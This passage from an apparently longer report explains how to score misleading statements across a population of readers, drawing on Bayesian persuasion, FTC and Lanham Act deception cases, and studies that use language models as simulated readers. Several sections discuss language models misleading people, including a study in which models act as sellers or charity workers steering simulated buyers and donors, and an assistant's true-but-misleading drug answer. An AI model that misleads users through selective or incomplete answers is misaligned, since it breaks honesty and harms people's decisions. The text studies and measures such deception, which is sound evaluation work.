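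In other models the sender knows the prior but worries about what else the receiver might learn. Dworczak and Pavan (2022), in *Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best*, consider a defendant who is innocent with probability 1/2 and guilty of a misdemeanour or a felony with probability 1/4 each. The judge convicts if guilt is at least 2/3 likely, and gives the maximum sentence if a felony is at least as likely as a misdemeanour. A prosecutor who controls all the evidence should say "guilty" about every guilty defendant and half of the innocent ones. The judge is then exactly 2/3 sure of guilt when the prosecutor says "guilty", and gives the maximum sentence three quarters of the time.

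A hostile witness could ruin this plan by occasionally revealing that a defendant committed a felony. Whenever the witness stayed quiet, the judge would then be slightly less than 2/3 sure of guilt and would acquit. Revealing everything would protect the prosecutor, but Dworczak and Pavan show that it is better to identify every innocent defendant and say only "guilty" about the rest. The prosecutor then does as well as under full disclosure if the witness is hostile, and better if there is no witness.

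The prosecutor's caution benefits innocent defendants but not those who committed misdemeanours. When the judge hears "guilty" about one of the latter and no witness appears, the judge's probability for the true state doubles from 1/4 to 1/2, so the change score over the three states is −1 bit. On the question of whether the crime was a felony, though, the judge's probability for the correct answer falls from 3/4 to 1/2, a loss of 0.58 bits, and the judge imposes the maximum sentence. The prosecutor has no reason to correct this, because being corrected by a witness would leave the prosecutor no worse off than full disclosure.

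Kitano and Yanagita (2026), in *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion*, identify which patterns of choice would show that a sender is guarding against such leaks. Their sender judges each plan by the worst of the more informative plans that might replace it, for example because the receiver checks the message with another expert. Saying nothing is an exception because it leaves no message to check, so nothing can leak. The sender may therefore choose silence even when speaking would serve the sender better if nothing leaked. Silence protects the sender from what receivers might find out, and leaves receivers with their prior beliefs.

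## Counting the readers pushed past a threshold of belief

The worst change score depends on one reader, and an average can combine a large loss for a few readers with a small loss for the rest. An evaluator can instead count the readers whose belief in a chosen falsehood rises past a threshold t, such as 0.5 or 0.8. The *threshold score* of an utterance is the share of a family of readers who gave the falsehood a probability below t before the utterance and above t after it.

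Suppose the question has two answers, and the utterance is R times as likely under the false answer as under the true one. By the odds form of Bayes' rule, a reader with a prior of q for the falsehood ends up with odds of R × q / (1 − q) on it. These odds put the reader above the threshold if they exceed t / (1 − t). Solving for q, and adding the condition that the reader started below t, gives the readers who cross:

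t / (t + R(1 − t)) < q < t

With R at 3 and t at one half, the limits are 0.25 and 0.5. Readers below the lower limit were too sure of the truth for the sentence to push them past the threshold, and readers above the upper limit already believed the falsehood. If the audience's priors are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a quarter of the readers cross the threshold. The table compares this audience with one whose priors are spread evenly from 0 to 0.2, so everyone starts at least 80% sure of the truth.

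| Priors for the falsehood | R | Pushed past 0.5 | Pushed past 0.8 | Average change score | Worst change score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 3 | 25% | 23% | 0.93 bits | 1.58 bits |
| 0 to 1 | 10 | 41% | 51% | 2.25 bits | 3.32 bits |
| 0 to 0.2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.26 bits | 0.49 bits |
| 0 to 0.2 | 10 | 55% | 0 | 0.87 bits | 1.49 bits |

When R is 10, the sentence pushes a larger share of the well-informed audience than of the mixed audience past one half, although the well-informed audience's average loss is much smaller. This is because half of the mixed audience already believed the falsehood, so they were past one half before they read the sentence.

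The evaluator no longer has to choose one prior, but now needs to know how priors vary across the audience. For a single sentence, the evaluator needs only the share of readers whose prior for the falsehood lies in a certain range. If R is 3 and t is one half, that range is 25% to 50%. If R is 10, it is 9% to 50%. The evaluator can estimate these shares with a survey or by simulating a population of readers.

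With three or more states, R varies from reader to reader, so the evaluator has to update each reader separately. Some readers may cross the threshold in the other direction. When the trial record is weak, "Some trials found a benefit" raises reader A's probability that the record isn't weak from 0.60 to 0.68, past a threshold of two thirds. The same sentence lowers reader B's from 0.80 to 0.75, back under a threshold of 0.78. It is best to report the number of readers crossing in each direction separately, since subtracting one from the other can make a sentence that misleads many people look harmless.

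### A small group that is badly misled

Suppose that 95 of 100 readers give the falsehood a probability of 2%, the other five give it 40%, and R is 10. The 95 end up at 17% and lose 0.24 bits each, while the five end up at 87% and lose 2.2 bits each. The average loss is 0.34 bits, the worst loss is 2.2 bits, and 5% of readers cross one half.

If all hundred readers had started at about 3%, the average would again be 0.34 bits, but they would all end up at about 23%, below the threshold. The average therefore can't distinguish a large loss for a few readers from a small loss for many. The worst loss shows how large the loss can be but not how many readers suffer it, because it would still be 2.2 bits if 95 readers had started at 40%. The threshold score counts the readers who cross but ignores how far past the threshold they go, so it would still be 5% if the five had ended up at 51%.

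Whether 5% is acceptable is a separate judgement. A rule that ignored anything below 10% would leave these five readers unprotected. If an evaluator can identify them in advance, for instance as patients with a particular illness, the evaluator can score them as a separate family, in which everyone crosses the threshold.

The threshold score is less sensitive than the other two scores to readers with extreme priors. In the RSA model, when every trial found a benefit and the assistant says only "some", a reader's probability for "all" falls from p to p². If readers' priors are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average loss is 1.44 bits and the worst loss has no limit. If the likelihood ratio were instead 3 for every reader, the average loss would be 0.93 bits and the worst 1.58 bits. The share of readers pushed past one half in the false belief that some trial failed differs less, at 21% in the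 RSA model and 25% with the fixed ratio. An evaluator who is unsure how readers interpret the speaker may therefore still get a usable count.

### Choosing the threshold

If readers face a decision, it can fix the threshold. Suppose a drug doesn't work, and a patient is deciding whether to take it. Taking a useless drug would cost the patient c in side effects and money, and taking a working one would bring a net benefit of b. A patient who gives the drug a probability q of working should take it if q × b is greater than (1 − q) × c, which means that

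t = c / (b + c)

t is 0.2 if the benefit is four times the cost, and 0.8 if the cost is four times the benefit. With t set this way, the threshold score is the share of patients whom the utterance leads to the wrong decision. Multiplying that share by c gives the average harm per patient.

Patients differ in how they weigh drawbacks and benefits, so an evaluator with enough data can compare each patient's belief with that patient's own threshold. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also takes consumers' preferences as given, without asking whether they are objectively justified. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, a misleading claim has to be *material*, meaning likely to affect what consumers choose or do, and injury exists if they would have chosen differently without the deception.

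An evaluator can also find the threshold by observing the level of belief at which people act. Survey answers make this difficult. In a case about tax software, one company counted the people who gave the highest answer when asked whether they could file for free. The FTC pointed out that if the highest answer was "I am certain", the count would miss everyone who thought they probably could. Those people may still start filling in the form.

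The score jumps at the threshold t, wherever it is set. With t at 0.5, it counts a reader whose belief in the falsehood rises from 49% to 51%, a loss of 0.06 bits, but not one whose belief rises from 51% to 99%, a loss of 5.6 bits, or from 5% to 49%, a loss of 0.9 bits. For the well-informed audience in the table, with R at 10, the score is 88% if t is 0.2, 55% if t is 0.5, and zero if t is 0.72 or more.

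The jump also distorts how blame is divided among a series of sentences. Suppose the same audience hears two independent sentences, each with R = 3. The first pushes nobody past one half and the second pushes half the audience past it, although both are equally strong evidence for the falsehood. As with worst change scores, scoring the whole answer is better than scoring each sentence separately.

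One remedy is to report the share for every threshold. A reader who moves from q to q′ crosses all the thresholds in between, so a plain average of the shares over all thresholds from 0 to 1 equals the audience's average rise in belief in the falsehood. (This counts downward crossings as negative.) For the mixed audience with R at 3, that is about 18 percentage points. If each threshold instead has a weight of 1 / (1 − t), one reader's total is

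ln( (1 − q) / (1 − q′) )

Since 1 − q is the reader's prior for the truth and 1 − q′ is the posterior, this is the change score with natural logarithms instead of base-2 ones. The average change score is therefore a sum of threshold scores that gives the most weight to thresholds near certainty. An evaluator who knows what decision readers face has good reason to use only that decision's threshold. If readers will use their beliefs in many unknown ways, a sum over thresholds makes more sense, although the logarithm's weights are only one possible choice.

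### The FTC's "significant minority"

The FTC's reasonable-consumer test restricts the family of readers. Under a footnote to the FTC's policy statement, a material practice is deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority" of reasonable consumers, but the statement gives no percentage. A reading can be reasonable even if most consumers don't share it.

The restriction keeps the standard from becoming a worst-case test. The FTC quotes its 1963 *Kirchner* decision, where it observed that a few people may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. A baker does not deceive the public merely because an "insignificant and unrepresentative segment" of the audience misunderstands the name. The agency also asks whether a practice is likely to mislead, so it doesn't have to find anyone who was actually deceived.

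Consumers' prior beliefs can decide a case. In 1976, the FTC dismissed a complaint alleging that buyers wrongly believed a company's unmarked craft goods, sold in Alaska, were made by Alaska Natives. The goods carried no claim, so the case depended on what buyers assumed when they saw them, and the FTC was unwilling to guess what that was.

A dispute over Intuit's tax program, TurboTax, shows the difficulties of counting. Intuit's advertisements repeated the word "free", but the free edition was only for what the company called simple returns, which excluded about two thirds of taxpayers. In January 2024, the FTC ruled that the advertisements were deceptive. Its evidence included a test that Intuit had commissioned in 2020. In that test, 33% of the people who saw only the brand name agreed that TurboTax "allows me to file my taxes for free". Among those who saw one of four advertisements,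 between 45% and 57% agreed.

If the groups were otherwise alike, the advertisements moved a net 12% to 24% of viewers into that belief. The comparison group matters because a third of people held the belief without seeing the advertisement, and for some of them it was true. Adding a small-print disclosure did not make an advertisement less misleading than the rest, as 48% of its viewers still agreed.

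The FTC's expert, Nathan Novemsky, surveyed only people who could not use the free edition. Among those who had not used TurboTax in the previous three years, 52.7% wrongly thought they could file for free, as did 24.1% of those who had used a paid version. Intuit objected that Novemsky had shown respondents no advertisements and had no control group. The FTC replied that he was measuring beliefs formed over years of advertising, and that it might be impossible to find people the advertising had not reached.

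That is a reasonable defence of the survey, but it means that the percentages, like the level score, describe what people believed without showing how many believed it because of the advertisements. For evidence of that effect, the FTC relied partly on Intuit's own test and partly on the participants, about 73% of whom named the advertisements, the website or both as a source of their mistake. People's accounts of where their beliefs came from are weaker evidence than a comparison group, and the administrative judge who first heard the case gave little weight to Novemsky's conclusion about the source.

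Intuit's expert counted behaviour instead of beliefs, and concluded that at most 510 of 55.5 million customers might have bought a paid product because of deception. He had excluded 17.6 million people who logged in or opened an account and then left without filing. The FTC gave the figure no weight, because people may leave without filing when they discover that a "free" product isn't free for them.

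Intuit also argued in its appeal that reasonable consumers expect free tax offers to come with conditions, which is a claim about both their prior beliefs and how they interpret advertising. If every viewer had thought this way, R would have been close to 1 for people with complicated returns, and the advertisements would have pushed almost none of them past any threshold. The rise in Intuit's own test suggests that many viewers did not think this way.

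In March 2026, a federal appeals court vacated the FTC's order against Intuit. Writing for the court in *Intuit, Incorporated versus Federal Trade Commission*, Judge Jones (2026) held that claims of deceptive advertising belong in the courts and not before the agency's own judges. The court did not decide whether the advertisements were misleading or whether the agency had used the right standard of deception.

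Sellers can also exploit beliefs that consumers already hold. In a case about the Ab Force, a belt sold for the abdominal muscles, FTC staff argued in a brief (2004) that a survey need not control for such beliefs when the seller clearly meant to exploit them. The FTC later found that the advertisements had conveyed false claims indirectly, and that a consumer test confirmed this.

The crossing formula is a reason to keep the control group even then. A control group rightly removes readers who already believe the falsehood from the count, since they are already above the threshold. Readers just below the threshold, whom a seller can most easily exploit, stay in the count because only the advertisement takes them across.

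A count of people also leaves out how much each one loses. Before the FTC adopted its 1983 statement, its chairman suggested that a misleading advertisement for denture cream would not be deceptive, because buyers would lose only a little before they found out. Commissioner Michael Pertschuk objected to requiring large losses. His objection is strong when the audience is large, since small losses to millions of people can add up to more than a large loss to a few. In the final statement, from which Pertschuk dissented, the FTC said it would look closely at cases about cheap, frequently bought products before issuing a complaint, because sellers who want repeat customers have little reason to mislead them.

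In July 2026, the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement that would apply the law of deception to AI companies. Under the proposal, companies that distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological purposes could be deceiving consumers who reasonably expect objectivity and accuracy. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), the proposal distinguishes deliberate steering from "hallucinations", which are errors from technical limits and do not by themselves break the law. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) objects that the agency would decide which AI outputs are accurate enough. Calculating a threshold score requires a similar judgment, because someone has to decide which belief is false. The eligibility rules settled that for TurboTax, but people will disagree about it on contested political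 questions.

### Survey percentages in Lanham Act cases

The Lanham Act, a US federal law, lets companies sue competitors for false advertising. If a claim is literally false, a court doesn't need to know how many people it misled. If the claim is true or ambiguous, the company suing must show that it deceives, or tends to deceive, "a substantial portion of the intended audience". Courts usually rely on consumer surveys for this, so their rulings contain percentages.

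Judge Ambro (2002), in *Novartis Consumer Health, Inc. v. Johnson & Johnson-Merck Consumer Pharmaceuticals Co*, considered an antacid called Mylanta Night Time Strength. Antacids wear off within an hour, but about 30% of people who saw the label thought the product would work all night. Fewer than 5% thought so in a control group that saw Mylanta Extra Strength, and the court subtracted the control group's figure to get 25%. Because 60% of the people who took away the message had mentioned the product's name, the court reasoned that the name alone had misled at least 15%. The manufacturer wanted to count only answers to the questions specifically about the name, which would have left fewer than 5%, but the court ruled that 15% was enough.

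Ambro also reviewed earlier cases, in which courts had accepted 23% and had assumed that 20% would be enough. In a 1982 dispute between Coca-Cola and Tropicana, the court found that a significant number of consumers were likely to be misled, based on a survey figure of only 7.5%.

Even a higher percentage may not prove that a label is misleading. A rival sued Bacardi over the label of its "Havana Club" rum, which was made in Puerto Rico. According to Kelley Drye's *Third Circuit Indicates Judicial Disenchantment With Consumer Survey Evidence*, the rival's survey purported to show that the name led 18% of consumers to think the rum came from Cuba or contained Cuban ingredients. But the label also said "Puerto Rican Rum". Judge Jordan (2011) wrote that no reasonable interpretation of the whole label could be misleading, so the rival lost despite the survey. As under the FTC's standard, judges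 decide which readings are reasonable before they consider how many consumers were misled.

Subtracting the control group's share gives the net share of people who cross the threshold. If a label pushes 20% of readers into a false belief and corrects another 10% who already held it, the survey shows a difference of 10 percentage points. Respondents also report what message they received, not how strongly they believe it, so the wording of each survey sets an implicit threshold.

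Another dispute concerns which readers belong in the total. In 1994, the court that later decided the Mylanta case considered commercials that called Maalox the "strongest antacid". This was true of the liquid version in laboratory tests, but Maalox was not the strongest at relieving heartburn. When interviewers asked what the product was strongest at doing, about 90% of people said giving relief. The majority dismissed this result because the question was leading. Samuel Alito, then a judge on that court, argued in his dissent in *Johnson & Johnson-Merck Consumer Pharmaceuticals Company v. Rhone-Poulenc Rorer Pharmaceuticals, Inc* that the total should include only people who attach some meaning to the claim. Otherwise an advertiser could deliberately mislead the public and then defend itself by showing that most viewers weren't paying attention.

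If one viewer in five pays attention and the claim misleads 90% of those who do, it misleads 18% of all viewers. The 18% is a better measure of the total harm, but the 90% better reflects how misleading the sentence is. Alito acknowledged that people who interpret a claim only when an interviewer asks may understand it differently from those who do so unprompted, though he thought the difference would be too small to matter in this case.

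### Misleading as a tendency

Both legal standards concern an utterance's likely effect across an audience. Miller's philosophical account in *A Misleading Tendency* supports this approach, proposing that a communicative act is misleading if and only if it "has a tendency to cause others to reason badly". She argues that earlier accounts, which required a false belief, overlook attempts to mislead that fail or have some other effect.

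Whether an utterance tends to mislead doesn't depend on what happens to one person. "The company stopped the trial early" may be misleading even if its first reader knows why the company stopped, and one buyer's mistake about Danish pastry doesn't make the name misleading. An evaluator has to consider how a range of readers would respond, which is a reason to score the utterance over a family. The account doesn't specify which family, and the choice matters because an utterance may tend to mislead patients but not doctors.

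Miller's definition fits the threshold score less well in another respect, because the score counts false beliefs and her definition concerns bad reasoning. A Bayesian reader with the right likelihoods reasons perfectly and can still cross the threshold. For example, Pruss's researcher makes no error in reasoning when a freak sample leads them to conclude that a beneficial drug is deadly. The threshold score would count the researcher as misled, but on Miller's account, evidence that leads people to false beliefs only through bad luck is not misleading.

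The TurboTax survey contains a case closer to hers. Of the respondents who hadn't recently used TurboTax and whose returns did not qualify as simple, 55% thought their returns qualified. Novemsky attributed this partly to wishful thinking, since people prefer the answer that saves them money. A family of only ideal Bayesian readers would leave out that error, so an evaluator who accepts Miller's account needs to include readers who reason as people actually do.

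## Simulated readers in tests of AI systems

Surveying people before and after they read each output is slow and expensive, so some researchers who test AI systems use a language model to simulate the reader. The model supplies the prior and the posterior, but the likelihoods remain hidden inside it.

### Belief misalignment

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, measure how far a conversation moves someone away from the truth. They had language models act out four situations: a seller persuades a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advises a patient, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two agents bargain over books, hats and balls. The first three involve five facts each, such as whether the house has a garage. A model estimates what the other party believes about each fact at the start and after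 each of the speaker's turns. The resulting score is called *belief misalignment*:

belief misalignment = (final error − initial error) / number of speaker's turns

The error is the total distance between belief and truth across the facts. Belief misalignment is therefore a change score that uses plain distances instead of logarithms. In one example, a buyer starts out believing that a house has all five features when it has only three. The seller answers honestly, and the error falls from 2 to 0 over three updates, giving a score of −0.67. An alternative score, which measures how much beliefs change in either direction, wrongly rates this honest seller as fairly deceptive.

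Twenty people then rated how deceptive 60 of the conversations were, 15 from each situation. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.79, and the size of the belief change at 0.74. Three scores based only on a model's judgments of the speaker's words had lower correlations, from 0.58 to 0.67. With 60 conversations, the 95% interval around 0.79 runs from roughly 0.67 to 0.87, so the difference between 0.79 and 0.74 could easily be chance. The raters also judged the speakers as outside observers, and nobody measured whether the conversations changed a real person's beliefs.

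The simulated reader supplies both the initial and the final beliefs, and the paper's examples show how much these beliefs affect the score. In one conversation, the simulated patient starts out right about all five facts and ends up wrong about two, for a score of +0.33. A patient who started out wrong about all five and ended with the same beliefs would have scored −0.5.

In another example, the simulated donor believes from the start that the charity has helped 100 children. It has not yet done so, and the charity worker avoids mentioning this. The paper concludes that the omission led to the donor's false belief, but the donor held that belief before the worker spoke. Just before the last update, the donor's beliefs are the same as they were at the start. In that update, the donor stops believing in the community kitchen that the worker has been describing throughout, and wrongly decides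 that the charity is new and has high administrative costs. Those two odd changes account for the whole score of +0.25. The omission contributes nothing, because a change score doesn't count existing false beliefs that a speaker leaves uncorrected. A tester who wants to catch omissions needs the level score, or a comparison with what the speaker could have said.

The model in these examples also reports each belief as a 0 or a 1, so if a reader goes from 95% to 60% sure of a fact, the change may not register. In effect, the score counts the facts on which a single reader's belief crosses a threshold.

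The published averages don't show whether the conversations made beliefs less accurate, because the paper rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. Raw scores for the house conversations ran from about −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling is linear between those ends, a conversation that changed nothing would score 0.67, and the reported average of 0.42 would mean that buyers' beliefs became more accurate on average.

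Abdulhai and colleagues varied the buyer's preferences and the seller's instructions and tactics. They write that the house scenarios also covered the buyer's possible prior beliefs, but they report no scores broken down by prior. The study therefore doesn't show whether a given conversation would get the same verdict with a different reader. Abdulhai and colleagues assume a rational reader, and they acknowledge that the score could be too low for a sceptical reader and too high for one who reads too much into small cues.

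They also left out connections between facts, which human raters would have found hard to judge. A buyer who is truthfully told that a house has many bathrooms might wrongly infer that it has many bedrooms. As with the trial that stopped early, whether such a remark misleads depends on what else the reader expects.

The simulated reader's starting beliefs matter more when developers train a model on the score. Abdulhai and colleagues did so with a small Llama model, and its average score on the house task was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version. This is a large improvement for the simulated buyer, but the training doesn't specifically reward the model for protecting buyers who start from other beliefs.

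### A family of nine simulated readers

*A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (Madhyastha, 2026) simulates nine types of reader. Its model, the *Bounded Pragmatic Listener*, adapts the Rational Speech Act model to people with limited attention and memory. The readers differ in how many layers of a speaker's intentions they follow, how much of their prior they retain, and how many remembered examples they compare a claim with. Each type produces a probability that the claim is true, and the model uses the mean and variance of these probabilities, among other statistics.

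Madhyastha calls the loss of prior detail *prior compression*. With two states, true and false, the formula simplifies to

compressed prior = w × full prior + (1 − w) × 1/2, where w = γβ / (β + 1)

Here γ is the credibility of the source, from 0 to 1, and β is how much detail the reader keeps. Suppose the full prior gives a claim a 90% chance of being true and γ is 0.8. A careful reader with β = 50 starts by giving the claim an 81% chance, and a hurried reader with β = 0.2 starts at 55%.

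The nine readers form a contamination class in which the contamination is always an even prior. Some are vague about what the evidence suggests, but none start out believing the opposite. If the full prior favours a claim, all nine initially give it a probability of at least 50%. The family includes no readers like A and B, who disagree about which false state is more likely.

Madhyastha tested the model on 5,000 fact-checked claims from each of two collections. On LIAR, which contains statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, the full set of reader statistics ranked a random true claim above a random false one 93% of the time. On MultiFC, which draws on 26 fact-checking sites, the figure was 84%. A baseline using simple features of the text and its source scored higher, at 100% on LIAR and 88% on MultiFC. The perfect score on LIAR is an artefact, because the ratings can be inferred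 from the speakers' records in that dataset. The reader model takes its priors from the same records, so its 93% may be inflated too.

Removing prior compression lowered the correlation between the model's beliefs and the fact-checkers' ratings from 0.53 to 0.46, whereas removing either of the other limits changed almost nothing. On the 427 claims that reported what someone else had said, the average error was 0.45 for simulated readers who followed no layers of the speaker's intentions, 0.51 for those who followed one, and 0.34 for those who followed two. Madhyastha suggests that teaching people to notice who said something, but not to question why, could make them easier to deceive. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the experiment had no human participants.

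More seriously, these tests reward the model for predicting whether claims are true. If all nine readers believed every true claim and rejected every false one, the model would get a perfect score, even though it would describe a population that nobody had misled. Truth ratings also can't detect that the assistant's answer about the drug is misleading. "Some trials found a benefit" is true, so a reader who accepts it counts as correct, whatever they conclude about the trial record. To test a model of misleadingness, researchers would need to compare its predictions with what people came to believe.

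### A dataset of likely interpretations

*RCMN* (Yi, 2026) comes closer to this by recording what a reader is likely to conclude. It contains 2,216 public messages investigated by fact-checkers, mostly from politicians and social media. For each message, it gives the likely interpretation, the interpretation that the evidence supports, the technique that makes the message misleading, its emotional intensity and its apparent purpose. For example, one post gives accurate figures for US poverty under two presidents. The likely interpretation is that Trump's policies reduced poverty and Biden's raised it, but the post leaves out the pandemic and the temporary relief programmes. Among the messages with an identified technique, unsupported inference was the most common, at 25%, and only about 16% relied on fabrication.

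Yi gave five models the claim and a short description of its context, without the fact-check. Their statements of the likely interpretation fully matched the reference 84% to 97% of the time, with Claude Fable 5 highest. The models were much worse at naming the technique. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.52, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.38 and the other three between 0.17 and 0.33, on a measure that weights every category equally and gives 1 for a perfect result. They were also poor at recognising messages that weren't misleading, though the dataset has only 63 of these.

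A high score on interpretations shows that a model can reproduce the dataset's account of a typical reader. GPT-5.6 Sol helped extract the evidence behind the annotations. A model proposed the initial labels, and people checked and corrected them. Nobody surveyed the messages' actual audiences. Yi acknowledges that readers may understand the same message differently, but each entry records only one likely interpretation, so the dataset can't show what share of an audience would reach it.

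### Comparing simulated readers with real ones

A tester could try to build a realistic family by giving a model many profiles to play. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, tested this against three surveys about false claims: 486 Americans on public health, 377 Americans on climate change, and 708 South Koreans on pandemic politics. The surveys recorded people's demographics, attitudes, habits and social contacts. Models including GPT-5.1 received each person's profile and answered as that person whether they believed, and would share, claims such as "Vaccinated individuals emit Bluetooth signals".

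| | Public health | Climate | Pandemic politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of believing and sharing, people | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| The same, simulated | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Variation in belief that profiles explain, people | 7% | 10% | 23% |
| The same, simulated | 83% | 76% | 74% |

Simulated people with similar profiles rarely differed in their beliefs, though real people with similar profiles often did. The models relied too heavily on attitudes such as trust in science and political leaning, and gave almost no weight to social contacts, which helped to predict what real people believed. Even averaged over all the models, the simulated beliefs correlated at only 0.24 to 0.32 with those of the people they represented. Changing the order of the profile or summarising its contents didn't fix these problems.

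A threshold score can be seriously wrong when simulated readers vary less than real ones. In the audience where 95 readers give a falsehood a probability of 2% and five give it 40%, the readers' profiles might not reveal who the five are, and a simulation might then give everyone the average, about 4%. A sentence ten times as likely if the falsehood is true as if it is false would raise all hundred simulated readers to 29%. The tester would report that nobody had crossed 50%, although five of the real readers would have.

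Borah, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *BeliefSim*, added beliefs to the profiles and had models predict whether individual people would accept specific claims. They used data from 318 participants in PANDORA and 409 in MIST. Models given only demographic details predicted less accurately than models given no profile. With both demographic details and beliefs, accuracy was higher than with no profile, at 65.6% versus 56.8% on PANDORA and 90.9% versus 88.9% on MIST. These figures are for whichever category of beliefs worked best, so they may overstate the benefit of choosing a category in advance.

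Surprisingly, the most useful beliefs were the most common answers that people of the same age group, sex, education or area had given to the World Values Survey, an international poll. Adding two of a participant's own judgments about other claims helped less, perhaps because two judgments are weak evidence of what someone believes about a new topic. The survey answers give everyone in a group the same beliefs, which is a drawback for a tester. Borah and colleagues also tried supplying the full spread of answers, but the results were unstable. A version with extra training reached 92.4% accuracy on a later MIST study. That is good for predicting who will accept a headline, but the task doesn't measure how a message changes anyone's mind.

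*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared how participants' beliefs changed after they read messages from their peers with how the beliefs of models playing those participants changed. The models changed their beliefs more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. Without the participants' initial beliefs, the models failed altogether to predict the final ones, even when given the usual details of demographics and personality. A tester therefore can't expect a persona to supply a realistic prior.

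Simulated readers may also know too much. *KnowledgeGain* (2026), which evaluates science news by what readers learn from it, notes that a model told to act like an average student may still work out the right answer from the wording of a question. Such a reader has too little to learn from a good answer and may start too far from a threshold for a bad answer to push them past it. *KnowledgeGain* makes its simulated readers answer from memory, without the article, and lets them say "I don't know". It also weights its personas by how common they were in a study of real people.

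On this evidence, simulated readers are useful for finding interpretations a tester might have missed, and for comparing many outputs before checking some with people. They can't yet replace a survey as the source of priors, or show what share of an audience an answer misleads.

### A proposed testing procedure

The following procedure is a proposal that combines the methods from the earlier sections. None of the studies of simulated readers tested it as a whole.

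1. Fix the question and list its possible answers before looking at the AI system's output. Score long outputs by the claims they make, and check whether a reasonable alternative list of states changes the verdict.

2. Ask people from the intended audience how likely the system would be to give this answer in each state, instead of counting how often it really does. Compare the replies of people with different priors, and if their likelihoods differ, score those groups separately.

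3. Check the all-priors condition, which shows whether the likelihoods alone settle the direction. If they do, the tester needs priors only to find the size of the effect.

4. Measure the audience's priors with a survey, including how people divide their belief among the false states. If a survey isn't possible, choose a set of priors and explain its shape and size.

5. Report the range of change scores, the reversal level (how much contamination of the assumed prior would change the verdict), and the share of readers whom the answer pushes past a threshold in each direction.

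For the drug answer, steps 1 to 3 do not determine the direction, because the sentence is more likely for a mixed record than for a weak one, but less likely for a strong record than for a weak one. Suppose a survey then finds that half the audience resembles reader A, 30% resembles reader B and 20% considers the three states equally likely. Suppose also that patients will ask for the drug if they are more than 65% sure its record isn't weak.

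| Group | Share of audience | Change score | Reversal level | Belief that the record isn't weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like reader A | 50% | +0.34 bits | 0.29 | 60% → 68% |
| Even prior | 20% | +0.15 bits | 0.14 | 67% → 70% |
| Like reader B | 30% | −0.32 bits | 0.17 | 80% → 75% |

The tester would report that the answer misleads 70% of the audience and informs 30%, with scores from −0.32 to +0.34 bits. The tester would also report that it moves half the audience above the threshold for asking for the drug and nobody back below it. The result for the group with even priors is the easiest to overturn, so the tester should ask that group more survey questions.

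The arithmetic in steps 3 and 5 is sound if the inputs are right. The likelihoods are the least tested input. People may not be able to say how likely an assistant would be to choose certain words, and the likelihoods they state may not be the ones they use when they update their beliefs. In step 4, a survey's wording can shift the priors it finds, and there is no established way to choose ε without a survey. The threshold also needs evidence, because people may not act at the level of belief that a simple cost-benefit calculation suggests.

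A tester can check all of these inputs together by showing the answer to a separate sample of readers, measuring their beliefs before and after, and comparing the changes with the model's predictions. A tester with only a few important answers to evaluate could use these measurements instead of the model. With thousands of answers, the tester could survey readers about a random sample of them and use the model for the rest if its predictions were accurate on the sample.
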